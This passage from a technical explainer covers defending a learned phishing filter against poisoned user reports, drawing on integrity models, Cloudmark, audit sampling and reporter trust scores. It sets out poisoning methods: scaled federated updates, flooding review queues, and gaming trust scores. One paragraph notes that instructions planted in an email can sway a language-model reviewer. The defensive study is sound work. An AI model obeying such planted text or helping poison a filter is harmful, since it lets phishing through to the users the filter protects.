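A program therefore reads only from its own level or above, and writes only to its own level or below. If information passes from o₁ through a program s to o₂, then il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁). The same holds for every further step, so information cannot reach a higher level than the one it started from. A third rule stops programs from calling programs at a higher level.

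Applied strictly, the model rules out learning from users. User reports have a low integrity level, and the released filter has a high one. The retraining program needs a high level to write the filter, but a program at that level may not read the reports. The MITRE report acknowledges that the strict policy keeps programs from reading a lot of data, and it describes looser alternatives.

Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. After reading one report, a retraining program could still write a candidate model at the low level but could no longer change the released one. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything without losing its level, and its programmers are responsible for checking what it reads. Many feedback systems effectively follow the ring policy, so only the checks inside the retraining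 program protect the filter from bad reports.

Biba also describes a version that forbids nothing and only records, for each piece of data, the lowest level of anything that could have contributed to it. If a feedback system marked every training and test example this way, an engineer could see at once that a test set contained labels derived from reports. Marking the whole model would be less informative, because any filter that learns from users would soon carry the lowest mark.

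### Clark and Wilson's model: a certified way in

Biba's strict policy has no procedure for making low-trust data trustworthy, but businesses have to do this all the time. When a bank clerk types in a figure from a deposit slip, for example, it becomes part of the accounts. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, built their model around such cases in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their model, untrusted data becomes trusted only through a procedure that somebody has examined and certified. Each part of the model has a counterpart in the phishing filter.

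| Part of the model | Meaning | In the phishing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained data item | Data that nobody vouches for | A report, and the message it concerns |
| Constrained data item | Data that must stay valid | The labelled training set, the trusted set, the threshold and the released model |
| Transformation procedure | A certified program, the only kind that may change constrained data | The labelling process, the retraining program and the release step |
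| Integrity verification procedure | A check that constrained data are valid | A weekly comparison of labels with their records, with a sample relabelled by a second reviewer |
| Access list | Who may run which procedure on which data | Reviewers may label messages, and release engineers may release models |
| Separation of duty | No one person controls a whole operation | Nobody approves a labelling rule that they wrote |
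| Log | A record that allows later reconstruction and that nobody can edit | The reports, reviewer and rule behind each label |
| Certification | A person examines a procedure before the system relies on it | A security review of the labelling software, repeated after each change |

The access list also includes users, but a reporter may only submit a report. The system has to know which account submitted each report, because Clark and Wilson require authentication for anyone who runs a procedure.

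The most important rule for reports is that a procedure that takes in unconstrained data must either make a valid change or make none, whatever the input. The labelling process therefore needs a safe response to a report on a deleted message, to contradictory reports, and to 200 identical reports in one minute. Usually the safe response is to assign no label. The overlooked routes described above all break this rule, because reports reach the filter, the threshold or the test set without going through a certified procedure.

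Raff and colleagues suggest verifying the training set with digital signatures. When a labeller attaches a label, the system adds a signature, which is a code computed from the message and label with a secret key. If anyone later alters the message or label, the signature no longer matches, so an attacker can affect only new data. The signature doesn't show that the label was right, so a false label that got through the labelling process would still have a valid signature.

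Clark and Wilson's model has a similar limit when applied to reports. An accounting procedure can check that debits equal credits, but no comparable test can establish that a message is phishing. The model ensures that every label comes from a process the operator has examined, but even a carefully certified process can produce wrong labels.

### Designs that leave out the boundary

In online learning, a model updates itself after each new example instead of waiting for a scheduled retraining. For the simple model above, one common update rule is

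w ← w − η(p − y)x

where w is the list of weights, x the message's features, p the model's score, y the label (1 for phishing, 0 for harmless) and η a small number that sets the size of each step. If each report supplies y directly, pressing "wrongly blocked" on a message with a score of 0.95 sets y to 0 and lowers the weight of every feature in the message. With η = 0.1 and 20 features that each have the value 1, this single report lowers z by 1.9 and the message's score to 0.74. Other messages that share those features also get lower scores. The step is larger when the model was more confident, so a false report does the most to the weights when the filter was firmly and correctly blocking the message. Undoing the step later is awkward, because every subsequent update started from the altered weights. The operator has to restore an earlier copy and replay the good examples.

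Some kinds of online learning are easier to repair. *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005) discusses one such product with the founder of the anti-spam company Cloudmark. Its Immunity filter, designed for large enterprises, represented each known message as a point in a many-dimensional space and classified new mail by the points nearby. Each piece of feedback added a point, so deleting that point would presumably undo the feedback, and only similar messages would be affected in the meantime. Prakash said that Immunity was not vulnerable to common poisoning attacks, but he gave no test results in the interview. One false report could still have affected similar mail immediately, unless the company limited the effect to the user who made it.

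Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a standard warning against learning directly from users, but less is known about how it learned than the warning implies. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Tay was meant to learn about language from the people who chatted with it, and within 24 hours pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had it posting racist and sexist messages. In a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), Microsoft said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". After shutting Tay down, the company published an apology in which Peter Lee, a research executive, admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not explain what it was.

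Observers have offered different explanations. PCWorld reported a common belief that when users told Tay to "repeat after me", it both repeated what they said and added it to its vocabulary. An account in the AI Incident Database describes the repetition as a built-in function, and says that Tay separately absorbed some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. In its example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered with a remark about Hitler. That remark could have come from what users had taught Tay or from text used to build the chatbot before its release.

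Public accounts therefore don't settle whether conversations changed Tay's weights, added phrases to a store that it drew on, or in many cases just made it echo what people typed. Whichever happened, users' words reached the public without an effective check. Tay is good evidence that this is dangerous, but weak evidence about online learning in particular.

Federated learning leaves out the boundary for a better reason, to protect privacy. Each user's device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the weights to a server, which combines the changes from many clients. With a phishing filter, private mail would never leave the user's device. But the operator would receive weight changes instead of a message and a report, and a reviewer can't tell from reading them whether the labels were honest. NIST therefore treats malicious updates from clients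 as a form of model control, and says that attackers most often alter a model's parameters in federated learning or through suppliers.

If a server averages the changes from 100 clients, one client can get the full change it wants into the average by sending that change multiplied by 100. Limiting the size of each contribution is an important safeguard, but the server still has no direct way to check whether a contribution is correct.

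MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI, covers both altering a model's weights directly and training it on poisoned data, since either can change the model's behaviour. Attackers may not care which method they use, but the difference matters to defenders because they can inspect a training example before it affects the model.

### How Cloudmark separated reports from decisions

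Cloudmark's main system kept reports and decisions on different servers. It grew out of Vipul's Razor, an open-source program that Prakash released in 1998 so that the first few people to receive a spam message could warn everyone else. Prakash and Adam O'Donnell, a Cloudmark scientist, describe the later design in ACM Queue's *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*.

When a user reports a message, software on the user's side, called an agent, computes several fingerprints of it. Each is 14 to 20 bytes long and designed to stay the same when the message is slightly altered. The agent sends the fingerprints to a nomination server, which collects reports of "spam" and "not spam". At this stage the report doesn't affect anyone else's mail.

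A separate trust system, TeS, then examines the nominations and alone decides which reports are valid. It requires several trusted members of the community to agree, and it judges reporters by how well their earlier reports agreed with those of other trusted users. In the version that Prakash described to Haskins, each fingerprint has a confidence value from −100 (legitimate) to 100 (spam). Trusted "spam" reports raise the value, and "not spam" reports lower it. The system copies the fingerprint to the catalogue servers only when the value crosses a threshold.

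The catalogue is the only part that filters mail. When a new message arrives, the recipient's agent computes its fingerprints and looks them up on a catalogue server. If the server has them, the agent treats the message as spam. If it doesn't and the recipient thinks the message is spam, the recipient can report it, and the process starts again.

In Clark and Wilson's terms, the nominations are unconstrained data, the catalogue is constrained data, and TeS is the transformation procedure between them. Reporters must authenticate before nominating anything. The design also limits the harm from mistakes, because a false entry blocks only messages with the same fingerprint, and removing the entry stops the blocking. If a fingerprint covers both spam and legitimate mail, TeS marks it as contested and the system stops using it for blocking.

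Cloudmark used the same process to produce training data. Prakash told Haskins that more than a million people reported spam to Razor, and that the company used the reports TeS had verified to train its other classifiers, which it sold to businesses and internet providers. A report could therefore affect the catalogue or a trained model only after TeS had accepted it.

The design's weakness is that TeS relies on message fingerprints. Fingerprints protect users' privacy and require little bandwidth, but nobody can reconstruct a message from 20 bytes, so a reviewer who had only the fingerprint couldn't check whether the reporters were right. TeS measures agreement among people who have agreed before, which works well for mass-mailed spam because many people see it, but much less well for a phishing message addressed to three employees of one firm. The phishing filter in the running example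 stores the reported messages themselves, which reduces privacy somewhat but lets reviewers read them.

### What the operator gains

Weekly retraining mainly helps by giving the operator time to catch false reports. A false report on the phishing filter can't change the model until the next retraining, whereas online learning would apply it right away. The operator may therefore have several days to notice that 200 accounts are vouching for the same sender. During that time, reviewers can inspect the messages, and software can look for patterns across reports.

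If the operator discovers in March that an account belongs to the attacker, it can use the log to find every label that the account's reports helped to produce, including those from January. This requires the system to store the link between reports and labels from the start, because the operator can't identify the suspect labels from a training set that contains only messages and labels.

With this record, the operator can reverse the effect of suspect labels by deleting or rechecking them and training a new model from scratch on the rest. If the labelling process uses the current filter's score as evidence, a poisoned filter could also have caused wrong labels on messages that the attacker never reported, so the operator has to recheck any labels that relied on its scores.

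The attacker also loses control over labels, which NIST lists as a separate capability. If the operator successfully checked every report, the attacker would be left with what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, where the attacker supplies examples but somebody else labels them. The SpamBayes experiments showed that this can still do serious damage. The boundary also doesn't limit how far a model can move, since there is a proof that poisoned data alone can steer a model as far as direct updates can.

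Correct reports are delayed too, so a report about a new phishing campaign can take up to a week to change the model, by which time the campaign may be over. A separate check on individual messages can act sooner, as Cloudmark's catalogue did, without giving reporters access to the model.

### Confining a report to its author

A personal filter protects other users by applying a report only to the mailbox of the user who made it. If a user marks a newsletter as "not phishing", the filter can respond immediately, and nobody else has to trust the report. The attacker's 200 accounts are then useless for false reporting, because their reports can only let phishing messages into mailboxes the attacker owns.

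This protection works only if personal settings affect only the user who made them. An engineer might later notice that thousands of users have approved a certain sender and use that number as an input to the shared filter, which would recreate the problem of report counts. The system also has to protect users from their own mistakes. A convincing phishing message can persuade its recipient that the filter was wrong, and a stolen work password may also harm the employer, so the table makes an exception for confirmed phishing, which a user shouldn't be able to release with one click.

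Personal filters also learn slowly, because most people report very little. One compromise is to train a shared model that takes the labeller's identity as an input. Ferdinan and Kocoń, in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, tested this on Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled with emotions, grouped into four kinds of sentiment. They simulated an attack in which some labellers marked comments containing certain common words as negative, and measured how well each model predicted the honest people's labels. Their measure was R², which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for a model no better than always guessing the average.

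In one experiment, half of the labellers were potential attackers. When the attackers gave no false labels, the ordinary model scored 24.9% and a personalised model, which also received each labeller's identity, scored 28.2%. When the attackers falsified each label with a probability of one half, the ordinary model fell to 13.6% but the personalised model fell only to 26.7%, because it had learned to associate the false labels largely with the people who gave them.

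Ferdinan and Kocoń's second experiment, which varied the share of malicious labellers and included comments without the chosen words, was less encouraging. Personalisation made no significant difference when up to 30% of labellers were malicious. At 40%, both personalised models they tested did much better than the ordinary one, but at 50% only the more elaborate model kept a significant advantage. Few operators would expect so many attackers among all their users, but the share among people who press a particular button could be much higher.

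These results may not carry over to phishing. People can reasonably disagree about the emotion in a comment, so learning each person's view helps a model even when nobody is attacking. Whether a message is phishing doesn't depend on who reads it. A personalised model also needs earlier labels from each person, and an attacker can always open new accounts that have none.

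## Turning reports into training labels

Personal filters don't improve the shared one, so the operator still has to turn some reports into labels that apply to every account.

### Keeping reports and labels apart

The phishing filter stores each label in its own record, linked to the reports it was based on, and never changes the reports. If a reviewer rejects a "wrongly blocked" report, the message gets the label "phishing" and the report stays on file as the user made it. Overwriting the report would erase the evidence that the user had been wrong.

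*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling system at Pinterest. The system records which versions of the policy, the language model and the model's instructions were used for each day's labels. When the policy changes, the company can relabel old items so that they stay comparable with new ones. The operator of a phishing filter would need the same record if it began, say, counting fake job offers as phishing.

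*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) groups near-identical messages before review using a method called I-Match. I-Match finds which words from a fixed list occur in a message and converts them into a short code, so messages that differ only in other words get the same code. A spammer might happen to change a listed word, so the system computes codes from several randomly altered versions of the list.

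Grouping can greatly reduce the work of reviewing reports. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that cut 400 million advertising images to 400,000 for a language model to review, by selecting suspicious ones, dropping duplicates and sampling. The system then copied the model's verdicts to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. Copying also spreads wrong verdicts, and these can affect the next round because the system uses labelled images to find new candidates. The risk is greater with phishing, because a good imitation of a parcel notice may match the real one in everything but the link. The filter should therefore compare senders and links as well as words before it treats two messages as one case.

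### Why reports are a biased sample

Even if reviewers labelled every reported message correctly, the reports would give a distorted picture of the filter's mistakes. Users see missed phishing in the inbox, but wrongly blocked mail goes to the spam folder, and *The War Against Spam*, a paper about Gmail by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that many users rarely look there. However, Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) describes a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its website, in which 52% said they regularly checked the folder and only 12% said they never did. People who visit a site about viruses and spam are probably more careful than most, though.

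One-sided reporting can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the filter starts to block genuine invoices with QR codes. Few recipients look for the blocked messages, so few report the error, and nearly all the newly labelled invoices with QR codes are phishing. Retraining then strengthens the mistake. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* warns that this can cripple simple algorithms such as the perceptron, which learn only from reported mistakes.

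Taylor and colleagues considered sorting the spam folder by score to encourage people to check it, but noted that this would also help spammers, who regularly send test messages to their own accounts and could then see how suspicious each one looked.

Missing reports can also cause mail in the inbox to be mislabeled. Users correct the filter's errors but rarely confirm its right decisions, so the operator has to find examples of harmless mail among unreported messages. Taylor and colleagues note that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as harmless. Grouping the copies helps because one confirmed label then covers the unreported ones too.

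Reporting also depends on whom the content targets. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which Americans read mock comments and flagged those they would normally report. Participants flagged about half of the abusive comments. On issues such as party politics, vaccination and abortion, they were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other side. People probably report less in ordinary life, when nobody has asked them to look for abuse. Enock and colleagues cite a finding by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across.

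Checking the reports doesn't remove this bias. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to content violating its policies. An operator that saw confirmed reports fall by half couldn't tell whether the filter had improved or people had stopped reporting.

### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is for the operator to draw a random sample of all mail, reported or not, and have reviewers check it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends that platforms under the EU's content law estimate how many violations their systems miss in the same way, by having people label a representative sample of the content that is still visible.

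When mistakes are rare, a plain random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time. The operator can instead draw more heavily on doubtful messages and correct for this by weighting each message by the inverse of its chance of selection. If message i had a chance πᵢ of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if the filter was wrong about it and 0 if it was right, then

estimated number of mistakes = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled messages. A message with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 messages.

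Suppose the phishing filter blocks 300,000 messages in a week, of which 30,000 scored only just above the threshold. Reviewers check 300 of these doubtful messages, giving each a weight of 100, and 300 of the other 270,000, giving each a weight of 900. They find 90 harmless messages in the doubtful group and 6 in the other. The estimate is 90 × 100 + 6 × 900 = 14,400 wrongly blocked messages, or 4.8% of the total. Without the weights, 96 mistakes in 600 checks would have given an estimate of 16%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 10,000 to 19,000, mainly because six messages account for more than a third of the estimate. If users correctly report 4,900 wrongly blocked messages that week, they are missing at least half, even at the low end of the interval.

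Pinterest runs this kind of audit every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's moderation models, but Pinterest never uses the score as a label. At the same cost, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples that ignored the score. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. Relying on the score too heavily also widened the intervals. The most extreme setting they tried made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one, because a violation with a low score rarely enters such a sample and carries a very large weight when it does.

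If an attacker has already poisoned the filter, the attacker's messages get low scores, so an audit that uses those scores will seldom select them. The estimate is still correct on average as long as every message has some chance of selection, but the operator could wait a long time to see one of the attacker's messages.

Audits work poorly for very rare harms. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) considers violations that make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items. Even a well-chosen sample can contain no violations for many days, so the paper suggests reporting an upper limit on their prevalence instead. Reviewers' errors also matter more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half of the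 apparent violations are false.

Users can act as the reviewers, as long as the operator chooses what they judge. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* reports that Microsoft polled more than 200,000 Hotmail volunteers daily, sending each a copy of a randomly chosen message from their own mail, including mail headed for the junk folder, and asking whether it was good or spam. ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules* reports that users could not apply to join, because Microsoft randomly invited people whose accounts were at least six months old.

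A panel like this is much harder to manipulate than a report button. The attacker's 200 accounts can file as many "wrongly blocked" reports as all honest users together, but they would receive only 0.02% of random invitations. If all of them accepted and only a tenth of honest users did, they would make up 0.2% of the panel. In the Hotmail sample, though, each person got at most one request a day, so a message to somebody who received a lot of mail was less likely to be selected. Weights can correct for that, but not for the mail from known spammers that Hotmail deleted immediately, because none of it could be selected. A phishing panel would also get some wrong labels from recipients who believed the phishing messages.

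### What review stops and what flooding costs

An audit measures the filter's mistakes but finds few of them, so the operator still needs user reports. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) found that noisy feedback may do real harm to spam filters, so it is risky to train on every report and rely on the algorithm to average out the errors. According to Cormack and Kołcz's summary of this work, real people's errors did more damage than artificial random ones, and a learning method that handled random errors well was only mediocre with real ones. This makes sense if people tend to be wrong about the same messages.

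Suppose 700 of the 1,000 daily "wrongly blocked" reports are right. The attacker's 200 accounts then each file five false reports a day. Reviewers check 250 randomly chosen "wrongly blocked" reports a day and wrongly accept 2% of the false ones they see. Unreviewed reports produce no label.

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrongly blocked" reports a day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
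| Precision (share of reports that are right) | 70% | 35% |
| False labels a week if every report becomes a label | 2,100 | 9,100 |
| False labels a week with review | about 11 | about 23 |
| Correct reports that reach a reviewer each day | 175 | about 88 |

If every report became a label, the attacker would contribute 7,000 of the 9,100 false labels, or 3.5% of the training set. When reviewers check 250 reports a day instead, about 163 of those reports are false, and the reviewers accept about three of the false ones, or 23 a week. Filing more reports gains the attacker little, because even if every report in the queue were false, reviewers would accept only 35 a week.

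The other kind of damage has no such limit. The attack halves the number of correct reports that reach a reviewer, and 9,000 false reports a day would reduce that number to about 18. The filter would then keep blocking harmless mail that users had correctly reported. Flooding the queue therefore does harm even if reviewers never make a mistake.

The 2% error rate is also optimistic. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had professional security analysts judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing. Analysts working without AI caught 79% of the malicious emails, and on average only 42% of the emails they called malicious were. The analysts came from outside the company and were paid partly for speed, so an operator's own staff might do better. But if reviewers in the example accepted 20% of false reports, about 228 false labels a week would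 get through.

Requiring two reviewers to agree helps less than it might seem, because their errors usually aren't independent. If they were, two reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time would both accept a false report only 4% of the time. Cormack and Kołcz used labels from a website where volunteers sorted 80,476 messages into spam and legitimate mail. Two volunteers both gave the wrong answer on 1,467 messages, nearly four times as many as independent errors would have produced. A convincing phishing message is likely to fool the second reviewer for the same reason it fooled the first. The second review also halves the number of cases the team can handle, which makes flooding easier.

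Grouping similar messages into one case defends against flooding with fewer resources. The figures above assume that every report concerns a different message, but if the attacker's 1,000 daily reports concerned ten campaigns, reviewers would have only ten extra cases. To fill the queue, the attacker would have to send many messages different enough to count as separate cases. The operator can also reserve places in the queue for each kind of report, so that "wrongly blocked" reports don't displace "missed phishing" ones, and limit how many places one account's reports may take. Flooding doesn't affect the audit, because the operator doesn't use reports to select its messages.

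### Choosing which reports to review

Choosing which reports to check at random is fair but inefficient, since a report about a newsletter is as likely to be checked as one about a stolen bank password. Other methods make each check more useful, but an attacker who works out how reports are chosen can exploit the method.

| Which reports reviewers see first | Main advantage | How an attacker can exploit it |
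|---|---|---|
| A random selection | Shows what share of all reports is right | File more reports |
| Those that disagree most with the model | Finds the labels that would change the model most | Report phishing that the model blocks with high confidence |
| Those about the most harmful messages | Prevents the worst losses | Fill the queue with decoys that look dangerous |
| Those that affect the most people | Corrects many decisions with one check | Send decoys in bulk, and split the real campaign into small variants |

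Disagreement among several independent filters is a well-tested guide to which messages people should check. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes how researchers sorted a public collection of 92,189 emails by running existing spam filters and asking people to judge the messages on which the filters disagreed. Disagreement with a single deployed filter is much less informative, because every complaint about a filter disagrees with it by definition. After a successful poisoning attack, the method may miss the attacker's messages, because the filter and the attacker now both label them harmless. An older copy of the filter, or one of a different design, would be a better comparison.

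In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, a second anti-phishing product judged the reports first. Administrators had to decide only 689 cases, or about three every two days, and they overturned the product's verdict 50 times. This shows that a large company can keep the workload small. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because people decided fewer than a tenth of the cases, and the study measured employees' accuracy against the product's own verdicts, after the IT department had corrected some of them.

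Ranking reports by harm or by number of users affected can miss dangerous messages even when nobody is manipulating the ranking. A phishing message sent to three people in a firm's accounts department affects few users and may look like an ordinary invoice, so it would come last on both lists. The operator can reduce these problems by filling most of the review queue by rank and the rest at random. Attackers can't tailor messages to a random selection, and reviewing that selection shows what the ranking misses. The system should also store each reported message's probability of selection with its label, because those probabilities are needed to calculate weights that correct for the ranking's effect on the training data.

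### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read far more reports than people can. At Pinterest, a model with written policy instructions labels the audit samples at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Dobi and colleagues report that its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. They also found that recall, the share of violations caught, differed between models by roughly ten percentage points or more, and they insist on testing every model update against expert labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how the company compares models and instructions on quality and cost. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, so a labeling mistake doesn't remove anyone's content or enter a moderation model's training data.

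If a language model judged all 2,000 daily "wrongly blocked" reports in the example, flooding would no longer prevent correct reports from being reviewed. But the attacker could again get more false labels accepted by sending more reports, because the limit of 250 reviews a day would no longer restrict them. With a 2% error rate, the model would accept about 182 false reports a week, compared with 23 for the human team. With a 20% error rate, it would accept 1,820, or almost 1% of the training set.

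An error rate of 20% was realistic for one product in 2025. In Bono's trial, Microsoft's agent for sorting reported emails made no mistakes on 93 emails, but only 11 of them were malicious. Microsoft measured its recall at about 80% on larger samples. Bono expected later versions to improve.

Having people check the model's verdicts is less of a safeguard than it appears. Bono deliberately gave some analysts wrong verdicts with plausible explanations. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, its verdict made no significant difference. Analysts were therefore most easily misled by the kind of error that helps attackers deliver phishing.

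Bono concludes that analysts needn't look at emails the agent has judged harmless, since they would mostly agree with it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find more attacks per hour, but it's worse for training data, because attacks the agent missed would be labeled "harmless" without anyone checking them. An operator could instead have people judge a random sample of these emails without seeing the agent's verdict, and use the results to estimate the agent's error rate.

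A language model reviewer receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text, and may not keep them apart. A false claim in the email, or an instruction addressed to the reviewer, could therefore influence the verdict. The accuracy figures from Microsoft and Pinterest come from ordinary reported or sampled content, so they don't measure how well either system would resist this. This is more dangerous than a human reviewer who is occasionally fooled, because wording that works once will probably work on every copy, and the attacker can keep trying variations.

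The operator can limit the damage by letting the language model only choose from a fixed set of labels, and by checking its answer against facts that the email's text can't change, such as where the links lead and whether the sender's address is genuine. Text that seems to address a reviewer is suspicious and a good reason to have a person check the message. None of this guarantees a correct label, so it would be unwise to add a blocked message to the training data as "harmless" on the model's verdict alone.

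### When honest people disagree

Recipients can disagree about whether a message is spam even after reading it carefully. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* estimated that at least 8.1% to 21.2% of the Hotmail sample consisted of such disputed messages, depending on how much disagreement counted. The researchers tried giving every message in a campaign its majority label. Relabeling the training data this way improved the filter only slightly. The filter scored much better when they relabeled the test data, but only because the minority's complaints no longer counted as errors.

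Abuse is harder to define than spam, and the choice of reviewers can determine whose definition is applied. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, women wanted removal 33% of the time, men 30% and Asian respondents 39%. Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of different make-up and measured how much each team reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity perceived by women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

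In simulations, adding more votes per comment didn't solve the problem. When one randomly chosen moderator decided each case, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less well protected than others until they made up about 40% of the moderators. When a majority of five decided, the figure was roughly 70%. The five-vote results relied on estimates of many judgements that people never made, but the direction is expected, since a majority vote suppresses a minority's view more reliably than a single random choice does.

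Moderators can see both value and danger in letting users correct a model. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held design workshops with 18 people, five of them moderators, about an imagined phone keyboard that warns people when they type something toxic. One moderator wanted to see everything the model flagged in her Reddit community and mark what wasn't hate speech, because she thought members knew their own language best. She also worried about "bad actors intentionally providing it bad data", and about communities that would mark everything they disagreed with as not hateful.

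Her second worry can arise without fake accounts or lies, because a community can sincerely believe that its insults are harmless. Warner and colleagues suggest separate models for individual communities, which would keep one group's corrections from affecting everybody else. They acknowledge that this could let a racist community legitimise its own abuse. A platform that uses such models therefore needs some rules that no community can override.

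For phishing, the operator can settle many disputes by asking reviewers whether the message impersonates somebody, rather than whether the recipient wanted it. Separate labels for phishing, unwanted mail and harmless mail keep disliked newsletters out of the phishing data. If reviewers still disagree after applying the written definition, the system can record their votes and leave the message out of training. Pinterest sends such borderline cases to policy experts, who use them to clarify the definition.

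## Weighting reporters by their record

Reviewers of the phishing filter can check only a tenth of each day's reports, but the operator can use some of the rest by looking at each account's record. If reviewers have usually found an account's reports correct, its next report is probably correct too, and the operator needs fewer such reports before acting.

Suppose a message is equally likely to be phishing or harmless, and a reporter judges such messages correctly with probability p. If the reporter calls it phishing, the odds that it is phishing are p/(1 − p) to 1. Those odds are 19 to 1 for a reporter who is right 95% of the time, but only 1.5 to 1 for one who is right 60% of the time. Each additional independent phishing report from a 60% reporter multiplies the odds by 1.5, so it takes eight such reports in total to exceed 19 to 1.

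### A trust score for each reporter

Cloudmark published few details of how its trust system scored reporters. Zheleva and colleagues give a complete algorithm, designed for a large email provider. The algorithm assigns each user a trust score t between 0 and 1, which the user never sees.

1. When somebody reports a message as spam, the system computes its signature, the short code that near-identical messages share.
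2. If the reporter's trust is above a minimum, the system adds it to the signature's score. The score is therefore the sum of trust over all trusted users who reported that signature, and reports from other users add nothing.
3. When the score passes a second threshold, the system treats the signature as spam and blocks later messages that have it.
4. At the end of each period, such as a day, the system rewards users who were among the first to report a signature that it now treats as spam. Their trust rises from t to t + α(1 − t), at most once per period.
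5. When a user reports a message as "not spam" after the system has identified its signature as spam, the user's trust falls from t to t − βt. This can happen any number of times in a period.

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, a new user's trust rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and then 0.66 over three rewarded days. One contradicted report then halves it to 0.33.

The rules have two weaknesses. First, spammers know about their own new campaigns before anyone else, so rewarding the first reporter rewards spammers who report their own mail. Zheleva and colleagues recommend rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead, although they used the simpler rule in their tests on real data. Second, only false "not spam" reports lower a user's trust, so someone who reports a rival's invoices as spam loses no trust unless the operator adds a penalty for reporting mail it knows to be legitimate.

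### What trusted users caught

Zheleva and colleagues tested the algorithm offline on 30 days of reports about spam that got past a provider's existing filter. Users filed about 1.5 million spam reports and 30,000 "not spam" reports a day. Only about 15,000 of the daily spam reports were for clear spam, and the researchers measured coverage on those.

They began with users whose earlier reports had been prompt and correct, and let the algorithm add others. Groups started from a single day's reporters reported an average of 13% of the spam signatures that appeared over the following ten days. Combining the groups from 20 different days produced 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts, who reported 43.8%. The initial members of those groups alone reported 40.8%, so nearly all of the coverage came from choosing users with good records, and the algorithm's trust updates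 added only three percentage points.

These figures count a signature as covered if one trusted user reported it. A real system would have to wait for several reports, and coverage fell sharply when the researchers required more than one. They also had no reliable set of harmless messages, so they couldn't measure how often trusted users' reports would have blocked legitimate mail.

Trusted users were also faster, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for other users. Among the signatures that both groups reported, the trusted users' average response was at least a day earlier for 35.6% and slower for only 6%. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the researchers had picked the initial users partly for promptness. The data also recorded time in whole days, which is too coarse for a phishing campaign that ends within hours.

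The real data included no known attackers, and the system rarely had to lower its trust in a user. Good results on these reports are therefore weak evidence that the system resists manipulation, so Zheleva and colleagues also simulated it. They created 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users made up half of each day's reporters and were more likely to file a false "not spam" report (70%) than a correct spam report (30%).

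When trust was easy to gain and hard to lose (α = 0.5, β = 0.1), malicious users made up 14% of the trusted group, about their share of the population. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the trusted group contained no malicious users but also excluded 22% of the honest users, who sometimes made mistakes.

The defence became much weaker when the simulated attackers reported correctly. Even when they always did so, they made up less than 20% of the trusted group, a limit Zheleva and colleagues consider reasonable. But 20% is more than the attackers' share of all accounts, so at that point the trust scores were no longer excluding them from the group.

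The settings also matter a great deal. In the simulation, trust had to exceed 0.9, so a new account needed 22 rewarded days to join the trusted group. In the tests on real data, trust had to exceed 0.3, which takes two rewarded days. Those tests set the blocking threshold at 0.2% of the number of trusted users, or about 5.1 for a group of 2,558. Eleven accounts with two rewarded days each could have blocked a message.

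The design protects against an attacker who wants phishing delivered, because trusted users' reports can only block mail. "Not spam" reports can lower the reporter's trust but can't release blocked mail. An attacker with many trusted accounts could still block other people's mail, or stop reporting, which would reduce the system's coverage.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

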